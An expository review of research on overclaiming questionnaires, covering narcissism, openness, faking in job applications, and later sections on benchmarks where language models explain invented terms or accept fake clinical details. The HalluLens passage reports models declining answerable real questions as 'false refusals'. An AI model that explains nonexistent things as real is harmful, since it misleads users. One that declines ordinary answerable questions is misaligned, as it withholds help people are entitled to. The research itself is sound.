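The Paulhus Lab says on its website that extensive research has confirmed the technique's value, citing the studies from 2003 and 2004. Those studies came before the failures to find the same relationships, so citing them does not address those failures. A more specific defence is that most of the failures come from research settings where participants have no reason to impress anyone. In the 2019 paper, Dunlop and colleagues argue that overclaiming does indicate faking when people want a job and the items are relevant to it. Their argument supports treating the score as a sign of what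 people do under pressure. It gives less support to the original interpretation, that the score measures a trait students show even in an anonymous class exercise.

### Memory

Some people may overclaim because nearly everything they come across seems familiar. If so, they should make the same mistake in a memory test that has nothing to do with knowledge, by saying they recognise words that were not on the list they were shown.

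Williams, Paulhus and Nathanson (2002), in *The Nature of Overclaiming*, looked for this pattern among 211 psychology students. The researchers projected real items such as *Pygmalion* and the *Lusitania* on a wall, mixed with foils such as "El Puente", and the students rated how familiar they were with each. After five minutes on another task, the students saw 36 items, half of which had been on the wall, and rated how sure they were that they had seen each one earlier. Students who tended to say they had seen the items, whether or not they had, scored high on memory bias.

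Overclaiming had a correlation of .30 with memory bias and .24 with narcissism. Memory bias and narcissism were almost unrelated to each other. When the researchers used both as predictors, memory bias had a β of .28 and narcissism .22, so neither accounted for the other's association with overclaiming. The results fit the pattern that the memory account predicts, but also provide some evidence for self-enhancement.

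The result could also come from a habit of giving high ratings. Students gave both sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where high numbers meant that an item seemed familiar or that they were sure they had seen it. A student with this habit would score high on both tests without having an unusual memory. The reversed scale in the pilot study makes this explanation less likely, but that check involved 44 students and a different version of the questionnaire.

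Williams and colleagues also tested whether people overclaim automatically or after some thought. They showed each item for either one second or four, and made either 20 or 50 per cent of the items foils. They expected students who had more time, or who saw more foils, to become more careful. Neither change affected bias. Students who saw each item for one second were slightly less accurate, which suggests that the difference in time was large enough to affect their answers.

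The researchers concluded that overclaiming is automatic and that people who do it are probably unaware of it. It is plausible that overclaiming is automatic, though one second may be enough time to decide to bluff. But the experiment can't show that people are unaware of it. A person may nod quickly out of habit when others mention a book and still know that they have not read it.

### Openness and accumulated knowledge

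Overclaiming may also be a by-product of knowledge. People who read widely see many names and terms, often only in passing, so a foil is more likely to resemble something they half remember. If so, the number of foils people claim to know should rise with curiosity and education but not with dishonesty.

Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017), in *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had*, tested two predictions in four studies, covering six samples, and a meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies. The first was that people high in Openness to Experience, a trait that includes curiosity about ideas and the arts, would overclaim more. The second was that people low in Honesty-Humility, who tend to be insincere and self-centred, would too.

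Every study supported the first hypothesis and none supported the second. In the third and fourth studies, the researchers compared several explanations at once. The best explanation was that open people accumulate knowledge by exploring ideas and art, and that this knowledge leads them to overclaim. Time in formal education also contributed, though less. An earlier hint of this was the correlation of .25 between openness and overclaiming in the study by Williams and colleagues, which was about the same as the correlation for narcissism.

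The failure of the second hypothesis is evidence against the idea that people overclaim in order to deceive. It is weaker evidence against the original interpretation, because Paulhus and colleagues had associated overclaiming with self-deception and had found no relationship with impression management. A person can sincerely overestimate their own knowledge. But Honesty-Humility also covers modesty, and people low in it tend to think they deserve special treatment, so some connection should have appeared if overclaiming were mainly about self-importance. If overclaiming reflects self-deception, it is also unclear why Ludeke and Makransky found no relationship between it and the scale meant to measure self-deceptive enhancement.

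Scoring overclaiming with c makes its connection with openness hard to interpret. If open people know more real terms, they will get higher bias scores even if they claim no more foils, because c is calculated from hits as well as false alarms. To show that knowledge causes false claims, a researcher would have to find that open people also have higher false-alarm rates.

There are two ways to explain false alarms by open people. An open person may have come across so many chemical terms that they confuse the made-up term "cholarine" with chlorine. Or they may see themselves as knowledgeable about science and claim the term because they feel they ought to know it. The first would be an honest error caused by partial knowledge, while the second is close to self-enhancement. Both would produce the same correlation between openness and overclaiming.

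The results on ability do not settle the question either. If knowledge causes overclaiming, people who do well on vocabulary tests should have higher bias scores. In the study by Paulhus and Harms, the simple correlation between bias and the vocabulary test was .05 with the standard scoring and .11 with the yes rate. Both are far weaker than we would expect if knowledge had a general effect. Knowledge may still matter within a subject. A person who has read a little chemistry may claim to know more chemical foils but no more literary ones, and a total across ten categories would largely hide the difference.

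### Careless responding

Some people complete questionnaires without paying attention, particularly when they have nothing to gain. If these people get high bias scores, overclaiming should be related to signs of carelessness elsewhere in the same survey. Ludeke and Makransky found this relationship consistently across their bias measures, and it was sometimes strong. They found no such relationship with self-enhancement.

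The OCQ's scoring helps explain how this can happen. A person who picks ratings from 0 to 6 at random will claim about six in seven items at the lowest cutoff and about one in seven at the highest, whether the items are real or invented. Their accuracy is therefore zero, and their bias, averaged over the six cutoffs, is also about zero. The student averages from 2003 give a bias of about −0.41 at the lowest cutoff, and it must have been lower at the other five, because people claim fewer items as the cutoff rises. A person who answers at random therefore looks unusually willing to claim items.

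Reversing the rating scale would not reveal someone who answers at random, because random answers look the same in either direction. Accuracy is a better clue, since few attentive people would have a d′ near zero over 150 items. Carelessness can also lower the bias score. Someone who rates every item 0 without reading it gets the lowest score possible, and so appears modest.

When Ludeke and Makransky adjusted for careless answers, the evidence linking overclaiming to self-enhancement improved only minimally. Carelessness explains some of the variation in bias scores, but removing it does not show that the scores measure self-enhancement. Carelessness also cannot easily explain the 2003 findings about students, because people who answer at random have no particular reason to strike others as braggarts.

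### Questions about invented events

All these studies ask people to rate their familiarity with items on a list. If a general tendency to claim knowledge one doesn't have exists, it should also appear in other kinds of tests. *Complementary Indicators of Knowledge Purporting and Their Validity*, a preprint on a study of 301 people, reports a direct comparison of these methods. It calls the general tendency "knowledge purporting".

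The participants completed an overclaiming questionnaire and two other tests. In the first of these, as in the opinion polls about an invented law, they answered questions about things that did not exist, such as made-up historical events. The second test needs no foils. Participants rated their own knowledge and then had to demonstrate it, and the researchers measured the gap between the two.

The researchers analysed the results with latent variables, which are estimates of what several answers have in common after random error has been removed. Random error can make two tests seem unrelated even when they measure the same thing. With that problem reduced, the questionnaire was still only modestly related to the other two tests. A substantial part of what each test measured was specific to its method. The three tests were also related differently to the other characteristics the researchers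 measured.

A questionnaire and an open question can lead researchers to identify different people as overclaimers. One foil on overclaiming questionnaires is the "Troisdorf catastrophe", an invented event listed among real historical ones. A person might give it a 3 because the name sounds vaguely familiar, yet leave the space blank when asked what caused it. Another might give it a 0 on the list, where saying no is easy, but offer a cause when the question assumes the catastrophe happened. A researcher using only the questionnaire would call the first person the overclaimer, while one using only the question would choose the second.

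*Complementary Indicators of Knowledge Purporting and Their Validity* concludes that the disposition may be somewhat general, but that the choice of method matters more than it should. It recommends against equating any single test with the disposition. The same caution applies to the studies of personality, because the three tests related differently to other characteristics. Even if narcissism is unrelated to familiarity ratings, narcissists might still be more willing to explain what caused the Troisdorf catastrophe.

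## What makes people claim more or less?

People who differ in narcissism or openness also differ in many other ways, so a correlation with overclaiming cannot show what causes it. Experiments can, because the researcher assigns respondents to groups at random and changes one thing about their situation. Researchers have changed how expert people feel, which real items surround the foils, whether people know about the foils, and what people can gain by claiming knowledge.

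### Feeling like an expert

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested their suspicion that people judge whether they know a term partly by how much they think they know about its subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as inflation and home equity. The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

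The same pattern appeared in biology, literature and philosophy, and it was specific to each subject. People who felt expert in biology, for example, overclaimed biological terms in particular. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, notes that the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for people's confidence in their general knowledge.

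To test whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming, the researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz on famous American cities, a difficult quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Everyone then rated their familiarity with a list of American places, a few of them invented. People who had taken the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography than the other two groups. They were also more likely to claim knowledge of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

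Cashmere is a real town in neighbouring Washington, so some people may have placed it in the wrong state. But people were assigned to the three groups at random, so this mistake should have been about equally common in each. Comparison with the group that took no quiz shows that the easy quiz raised claims. Without that comparison, the difference between the two quiz groups could have come from the difficult quiz making people more modest.

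Fradera explains the results by a "feeling of knowing", a vague sense of having met something before. A person who knows the words metabolic, retrograde and complex may find "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" familiar. Such knowledge can't explain the effect of the quiz, since the groups should have known about the same amount of geography. Feeling like an expert was apparently enough to make people treat a vague feeling as recognition. As with any difference in bias, either their threshold for claiming to know a name fell or the invented names felt more familiar.

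### The other items on the list

The other terms in a questionnaire can have much the same effect as the easy quiz. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning examined this in seven studies for *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025). In one example from the summary by OBHDP (2025), the management journal that published the paper, invented finance terms such as "reversed index" appear either with well-known terms (bond, debt, annuity) or with less familiar ones (hurdle rate, realized volatility). People were more likely to claim to know an invented term when it appeared with well-known ones, although one might expect it to stand out more among them.

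The researchers think people draw conclusions about their own knowledge from the list. Someone who recognises bond, debt and annuity decides they know about finance, and then assumes they must know "reversed index" too.

If a researcher makes an overclaiming questionnaire easier by replacing "hurdle rate" with "bond", people may claim more foils even though the foils have not changed. They will also claim more real items, which raises the bias score further.

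### Knowing more about the subject

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to say they knew its invented terms. This was true even though experts usually feel like experts, which might be expected to make them overclaim more. The researchers pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. Expertise gave modest protection, which was greatest among people who considered themselves experts.

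These findings are compatible with the 2015 results because what people know and what they think they know are only partly related. Among people who know the same amount about finance, those who feel more expert tend to claim more invented terms, while among people who feel equally expert, those who know more tend to claim fewer. Fradera's title is misleading because it refers to experts, when the research concerned people who thought they were knowledgeable.

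The two effects can cancel out. In an invented example, self-rated knowledge predicts false claims with a β of .40, actual knowledge predicts them with a β of −.20, and the two predictors correlate at .50. The simple correlation between actual knowledge and false claims is then −.20 + .50 × .40, or zero. A researcher who gave people only a knowledge test would conclude that knowledge makes no difference. A similar cancellation may help explain why Paulhus and Harms found almost no correlation between bias and vocabulary.

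Atir and colleagues also found that well-informed people judge their knowledge more automatically, while less informed people deliberate more and may convince themselves that a term is familiar. For example, a novice might work out that a "fixed-rate deduction" must be a tax deduction at a set rate, and then feel they already knew it. Williams and colleagues found no change in bias when they showed items for four seconds instead of one, which seems to count against this explanation, but four seconds may be too short for that kind of reasoning.

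A little teaching can increase overclaiming. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students from a control class, and were more confident that they could answer questions about those terms in a task with incentives. The researchers found the same pattern after a class on psychology and law, and overclaiming was still higher two years later.

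The classes may have attracted different kinds of students, so in two experiments Atir and Dunning also randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed to know more invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even when their test performance was the same.

According to Atir and Dunning, the training increased overclaiming because it made people feel more expert and gave them a rough understanding of the subject into which an invented term could fit. Someone who has just learned that chlorine is a chemical element might think "cholarine" is one too. Overclaiming may therefore rise after a first course and fall again as people become real experts, but researchers would have to follow the same people for years to confirm this.

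### Warning people about the foils

People might be more careful if they knew that a list contained invented items, since claiming one could be embarrassing. In their second study, Paulhus and colleagues gave 239 students a narcissism questionnaire and a 90-item version of the OCQ. They randomly gave each student a cover sheet with a note that either some of the items did not exist or some were very difficult.

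Students who were warned had lower bias scores. Narcissistic students still claimed more than others, and the warning appeared to reduce their claims by about as much as everyone else's. Paulhus and colleagues concluded that a warning makes people more modest, but that their scores are still related to narcissism.

The effect of the warning is less certain than it seems, because the analysis included warned students only if they said afterwards that they had noticed the warning. Students who ignore a cover sheet may also rate items carelessly, and this rule removed them only from the warned group. Narcissistic students were also more likely to say they had seen the warning, even when they had not received it, which is in effect another overclaim.

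If a warning raises the threshold, people should also claim fewer of the things they know. For the average OCQ student, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would cut claims from 25 to about 17 per cent of foils and from 44 to about 33 per cent of real items.

In 2015, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested whether self-declared experts were merely trying to look good by warning 49 people that some of the terms were invented. If they were, the warning should have affected the self-declared experts most, because they could now impress the researchers by spotting the fakes. The warned group was more willing to say "never heard of it". But people who felt expert still claimed to know more invented terms, such as "bio-sexual", and the researchers found no sign that the warning had weakened the link between feeling expert and overclaiming.

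This counts against showing off as the main explanation. Showing off could still play a smaller role, because a group of 49 is too small to tell whether the relationship stayed the same or weakened somewhat. A show-off may also claim to know "bio-sexual" after a warning because they wrongly believe they can tell which terms are fake.

### Trying to make a good impression

In their third study, Paulhus and colleagues asked 76 students to complete short versions of several questionnaires twice, as a class exercise in faking. The students answered honestly the first time and tried to give an impression "as positive as possible" the second time. Their answers were anonymous and they all knew the overclaiming lists contained foils, but their bias scores were still clearly higher when they tried to impress.

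The students always answered honestly first, because earlier research suggested that people who fake first give less valid honest answers afterwards. Answering similar questions again can make people describe themselves more favourably, but usually by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Overclaiming rose by about half the standard deviation of the students' individual changes, so repetition probably explains only a small part of the rise. The second list also contained different items, and its foils may have been more tempting.

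More narcissistic students had higher bias scores, both when they answered honestly (a correlation of .21) and when they tried to impress (.17). Paulhus and colleagues estimate that full-length questionnaires would have raised these correlations to .34 and .29. They conclude that an overclaiming score reflects both a lasting trait and the situation. The experiment clearly shows the effect of the situation, but whether the trait is self-enhancement remains disputed.

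Applicants can easily fake better answers on a personality test, and overclaiming might show employers who has done so. Bing and colleagues found evidence for this in 2011, when students completed an academic overclaiming list as part of a pretend university application. In 2015 Feeney and Goffin tried something similar with a pretend application for a job in a shop, but overclaiming was only very weakly related to how much people inflated their personality scores, and almost unrelated to whether they admitted faking.

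Dunlop and colleagues suggest that Feeney and Goffin used the wrong list, an academic questionnaire, because applicants who want to work in a shop may see little reason to claim academic knowledge. Their explanation draws on expectancy theory, which predicts that people will fake when they want the outcome and think faking will help them get it. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after both results were known, and the two studies may have differed in other ways.

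They therefore tested it with 252 adults. Each person answered two overclaiming lists honestly, and again as if applying for a job as a graduate accounts clerk. One list covered topics relevant to the job, and the other used the OCQ topics that judges considered least relevant. When people answered as applicants, bias rose by 0.75 standard deviations on the relevant list and 0.43 on the irrelevant one.

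The bias score rose by 0.62 for the list relevant to the job and by 0.27 for the less relevant one. If accuracy does not change, a person who claims 25 per cent of the foils when answering honestly would claim about 48 per cent after the larger increase and about 34 per cent after the smaller one. People therefore claimed more even when the knowledge was of little use for the job, though the increase was clearly larger when it was relevant.

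The lists differed in more than their relevance, so it also helps to keep the list the same and change the job. A later experiment did this with 432 people on German university campuses, who all answered a general-knowledge list of 30 real items and 12 foils. Some imagined applying to be a science journalist, some a psychotherapist, and the rest answered honestly.

Compared with the honest group, bias was 1.14 standard deviations higher among the would-be journalists and 0.89 higher among the would-be psychotherapists. The difference between the two jobs was only 0.21, and was statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction. Applying for any job seems to have mattered much more than whether the list suited it, so the mismatch between list and job is a less convincing explanation of Feeney and Goffin's result. But in another mock application where the list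 did suit the job, overclaiming predicted admitted faking about as well as changes in personality scores did.

### When the reward is real

Imaginary applicants have nothing to lose if someone catches them, so they may exaggerate more than real ones. Dunlop and colleagues also studied 519 people applying to become firefighters, using a list about firefighting. Applicants with higher bias scores claimed more unlikely virtues on another questionnaire (r = .24). Among the 134 who reached an interview, those with higher scores also did more to promote themselves or flatter the panel (r = .21). But nobody answered the list under honest conditions, so the study cannot show how much the prospect of a job raised their claims.

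The researchers recruited online workers for an ordinary survey that included a list of political terms. Three weeks later, they invited the same people to apply for an unusually well-paid task that required political knowledge. The application included the same list, and nobody told the applicants to fake their answers. Among the 259 people who completed every stage, bias was 0.38 standard deviations higher in the application than in the survey.

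This is about half the increase for the accounts job, and some of it may not be due to the reward. The survey and the application used the same foils, so some applicants may have recognised them from three weeks earlier. The researchers anticipated this and let people answer that they knew nothing about an item, even if they had heard of it. Motivation probably played a part too, because people who thought their answers would affect whether they were hired overclaimed more.

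The researchers then hired everyone who had applied and asked them for opinions on eight political proposals, four of them very obscure and one nonsensical. The workers earned an extra dollar for each opinion but were told to skip any proposal they did not know enough about. Those who had overclaimed more in the application gave opinions on more of the obscure proposals and were more likely to give an opinion on the nonsensical one.

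Dunlop and colleagues go too far in calling an opinion on the nonsensical proposal a definitive sign of deviant behaviour, because some people may have sincerely misunderstood the proposal, as many poll respondents seem to have misunderstood the invented public affairs act. But the result does show that people who claimed foils to get the work also tended to claim knowledge they lacked once they had the work. Accuracy predicted the quality of their opinions on the obscure proposals and overclaiming did not, so an employer looking for people who know about politics would learn more from the accuracy score.

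### Comparing scores from different settings

Suppose a company finds that its applicants' average bias score is 0.6 higher than that of students in an anonymous study. It can't conclude that the applicants are more boastful, because people's scores rose by about that much when they imagined applying for the accounts job. The company would have to compare its applicants with others who answered the same list when applying for a similar job.

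A person's score in one setting may also be a poor predictor of their behavior in another. In the accounts experiment, Dunlop and colleagues measured how much each person's personality answers changed in a flattering direction when they applied. Overclaiming on the relevant list during the application correlated at .39 with this change. Overclaiming on the same list under honest instructions correlated at −.02, so it was almost useless for predicting which applicants would fake.

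Even within one setting, people need to know the same amount about the test. Paulhus and colleagues caution that the score loses validity if only some respondents are warned about foils. An applicant who has read about overclaiming questionnaires online has in effect been warned, and may look more modest than an equally boastful rival who has not.

To measure the effect of a setting, a researcher can test the same people twice, once answering honestly and once answering as applicants. Using one list both times may make its foils familiar. Two lists avoid this problem if half the group answers list A honestly and list B as applicants, and the other half does the reverse. The order of the two settings should also vary. The real items on both lists need to be about equally well known, because people who recognise more real items may claim more foils.

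## How do language models respond to items that do not exist?

A researcher can give the OCQ to a language model almost unchanged. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) did so with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as part of a set of ability and personality tests, hoping the questionnaire would detect the model's tendency to give false information. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score on 1 June 2023 and again the next day, so Speed decided that the test would not detect hallucination and left it out of later sessions.

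The scores don't support that conclusion. A perfect score presumably means that the model claimed the real items and none of the 30 foils. But the real items were easy, because most come from Hirsch's list of cultural knowledge, and nearly all of them will have appeared many times in the training data of a model trained on a large share of published writing. The foils would be far less familiar, so almost any familiarity threshold would separate the two. Real and invented names are harder to tell apart in obscure subjects, which the OCQ mostly avoids.

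Another complication is that GPT-3.5's ratings may describe an imagined person, because Speed first asked the model to pretend that it was not an AI. Speed did this after OpenAI's models kept answering personality questions with reminders that they were AI. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that it was answering as it thought a human would. Its ratings were still much better than those of the students in the 2003 study.

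The most serious problem is the form of the question. Someone who rates cholarine is in effect answering an existence question, "Is there such a thing as cholarine?" People who use a language model are more likely to ask when cholarine was discovered or what it is used for, which are presupposing questions because they assume that the substance exists. A model might answer existence questions perfectly but presupposing questions badly, as a person might with the Troisdorf catastrophe.

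### The same item in different questions

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models both kinds of question about 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms, such as "pericline circuit", and 25,510 are named things, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They made the concepts by recombining parts of real names and discarding any result that appeared in a very large collection of text. They tested 21 models, most on subsets of the list.

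The four main types of question were whether the item exists, what it means, when it appeared and where it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each answer was an abstention, which meant that the tested model expressed uncertainty, questioned the item, asked for more context or answered a different question. In every other case, the tested model had treated the item as real. On a sample of 120 answers, Gemini agreed with four human readers about as well as they agreed with one another.

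Six small open models, released in 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, answered questions about the whole list. On average, they treated the item as real in 16.2 per cent of answers about whether it exists and 33.4 per cent of answers about what it means. Google's Gemma 3 12B raised both averages, with rates of 46 and 87 per cent. Without Gemma, the averages would be about 10 and 23 per cent, and the rate for meaning would still be more than double the rate for existence.

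The next table covers 1,060 of the invented terms and some of the larger models. It gives the percentage of answers in which each model treated the term as real. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 32 | 44 |
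| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

The contrast is sharpest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, when set to do little reasoning before answering. It treated 4 per cent of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, and 55 per cent when asked what they meant. Both figures refer to the same terms, so the model must have explained at least half of them even though it did not say they existed when asked directly.

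A model that claims familiarity with 4 per cent of foils has a nearly 90 per cent chance of claiming two or fewer of the 30 on the OCQ. Speed could therefore have got a near-perfect score from a model that explains half of the invented terms users ask about. Such a model may not be bluffing, because a user who asks about a term as if it were real gives the model some evidence that it is.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, however. "When did this term first emerge?" presupposes that the term exists as much as "What does it mean?" does, but Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for only 1 per cent of the terms, which is lower than its rate for plain existence questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows much the same pattern. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question allows many plausible answers. A definition can take many more forms than a date, which has to be a particular year.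 Jung and Gonen also found high rates for questions about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other terms.

Readers can work out a meaning for some invented terms. For example, a doctor would take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The judge counted a cautious guess of this kind as an abstention, but not a confident definition. The rates for meaning may therefore include some sensible readings of unfamiliar phrases that were stated too confidently.

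The gap does not appear for every model and every kind of item, so an existence question is not always the easier test. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 29 per cent of 1,200 invented festivals, elections, accidents and other named things as real, both when researchers asked whether they existed and when they asked what they were.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models do not always explain fewer invented terms, even though they know more real ones. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms that the model explained fell from 23 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 14 billion, but rose to 14 per cent at 32 billion. The rise was steeper when Jung and Gonen asked where invented events and other named things were located. The 14-billion model gave a place for 16 per cent of them and the 32-billion model for 43 per cent, a larger share than the smallest model.

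Meta's Llama 3 models show a similar rise. The 8-billion-parameter model explained 26 per cent of the terms, and the 70-billion-parameter model explained 51 per cent. Two families are too few to establish a rule, especially as a developer may train the models within one family differently, but they do show that a larger model does not necessarily fabricate less.

The study's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually accepted few items as real when asked whether the items existed, but fabricated a great deal on the other questions. Jung and Gonen note that earlier researchers also found reasoning models more prone to hallucination. Their own study mostly compares models from different developers, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference.

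The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B. When asked about the meaning of nonexistent terms, it explained 55 per cent of them at low effort and 41 per cent at medium effort. These rates count only finished answers, and the model often ran out of space before it finished. At medium effort, it finished 80 per cent of its answers about meaning. Even if every unfinished answer had ended in a fabrication, the rate would have been about 52 per cent, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped a little. The comparison for questions about place is useless because the model finished only a quarter of them, and the true rate could be anywhere between 11 and 86 per cent. At high effort, it finished so few answers that the researchers reported no rates.

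Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, which Google trained further on medical material, treated 47 per cent of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90 per cent for the general model of the same size. But BioMistral 7B treated 76 per cent as real, compared with 67 per cent for the general model it was built on. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, treated 90 per cent of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64 per cent for the general model it was built on.

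These increases resemble what Atir and Dunning found among students who had taken one finance class. The cause could be similar if the extra training makes the parts of an invented term more familiar. But specialist training can also change how readily a model answers any question, and a test with only foils cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a hospital or law firm cannot assume that a specialised model will recognise when a term in its own field is invented.

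### What an abstention can hide

Jung and Gonen read 64 of the answers that counted as abstentions. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and 11 of those answers included wrong or invented information. For example, when they asked for the location of an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known accident. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave the exact date.

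Eleven out of 64 is 17 per cent, though with so few answers the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 28 per cent. These errors may matter a good deal for models with good scores. If a model fabricates on 10 per cent of the foils and 17 per cent of its abstentions contain false information, about 25 per cent of all its answers are false in some way. The extra errors concern real or supposedly related things, so they are not claims to know the foil. They could still mislead a reader, who may trust the second part of an answer more because the first part was careful.

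A model may also claim to know few foils because it tends to abstain on everything. Jung and Gonen checked this with common real concepts, each of which appeared at least 500 times in their collection of text. The models that abstained most on the foils, Llama 3.1 8B and two of the Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on the real concepts. In people, this pattern would suggest a high threshold for claiming knowledge.

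Some of these abstentions are reasonable answers rather than excessive caution. The judge counted an answer as an abstention if the model said that a concept had no particular date or place, and this type of abstention was more common for real concepts than for foils. A well-informed chemist might also say that nuclear chemistry was not discovered in any single place.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off more clearly. It asked 13 models, all released in 2024, to describe invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products, and to answer 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The table shows how often six of the models accepted an invented item and how often they declined a real question.

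| Model | Accepted invented items (%) | Declined real questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 8 |

Models that declined more real questions generally accepted fewer invented items (a correlation of about −.70 across all 13 models). Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent on the invented items alone, but it answered only one in six questions about real things.

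Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet declined the same share of real questions, but Claude accepted five times as many invented items, so caution does not fully explain the results. Bang and colleagues call declining a real question a false refusal because Wikipedia is probably in every model's training data, but a small model may have retained little of it. When Llama 3.1 8B did answer, 48 per cent of its answers were wrong, so declining was often reasonable.

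Acceptance rates also differed greatly between the two kinds of foil. For one set, the researchers mixed words from real names of species and medicines to make items such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For the other, they had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a "JetPrintIMIO" printer. GPT-4o accepted 66 per cent of the first set and 19 per cent of the second, and its overall figure of 42 per cent is the average of the two. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60 and 13 per cent.

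The invented animals may have been harder for models to reject because biologists have named so many obscure species that an unfamiliar Latin name could easily belong to a real one. A developer could therefore make a model look three or four times better by testing it on printers instead of animals. The models' ranking also changed somewhat between the two sets.

### Questions that make no sense

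The second version of Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, a related but different test, contains 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real terminology but make no sense. An invented example is "How should a company adjust its depreciation schedule for the viscosity of its shares?" Depreciation, viscosity and shares all exist, so a model can only detect the problem by understanding how they relate, whereas with cholarine it has to notice that cholarine does not exist. The two tests overlap a little, because the techniques listed in *BullshitBench v2*, the project's own description, include plausible frameworks that do not exist.

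Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade each answer. An answer is green if the model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage, amber if it notices some problem but works with the question anyway, and red if it answers as though the question were valid. Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, reports the share of green answers for models up to early 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share, at 91 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78 per cent and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 67. OpenAI's best result was 48 per cent, for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 48, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these figures no longer describe their best systems.

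Scores can change a lot between generations of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 12 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 43 per cent. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, because neither size nor reasoning explains Anthropic's lead. That seems likely, but the scores alone can't show which part of the training was responsible.

The ranking depends partly on how a model phrases its objections. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the test rewards a style of clear refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. The definition of green supports this. A model might reply that viscosity has nothing to do with shares, then explain how depreciation normally works in case that helps. The judges may give this answer an amber even though the model detected the nonsense. On PhantomBench, the equivalent answer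 would probably count as an abstention.

GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent, but it did not accept all of the other 52 per cent of questions, because some of those answers were amber. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, which might have helped its score. But the other two judges came from OpenAI and Google, whose models did worse, and the three judges agreed on about 80 per cent of the outcomes.

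More reasoning did not reliably raise scores on BullshitBench, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use extra time to build an answer. This fits the high rates at which reasoning models explained invented terms on PhantomBench, but GPT-OSS 20B explained fewer of them when it reasoned more. Larger models tended to score higher on BullshitBench, but on PhantomBench the largest Qwen and Llama models did worse than smaller ones. Larger models may be better at recognizing that a question is incoherent but no better at noticing that a name is unfamiliar.

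### Invented details inside a task

A question can mention a foil without being about it. For example, a doctor asking for advice about a patient may include the name of a test that a colleague misspelt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation in *Multi-model assurance analysis* with 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

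On average, the six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 66 per cent of answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 50 to 82 per cent. When the researchers added a line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the average fell by a third, to 44 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, from 53 to 23 per cent. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the senior researchers says the warning cut errors nearly in half, which overstates the average reduction and understates GPT-4o's.

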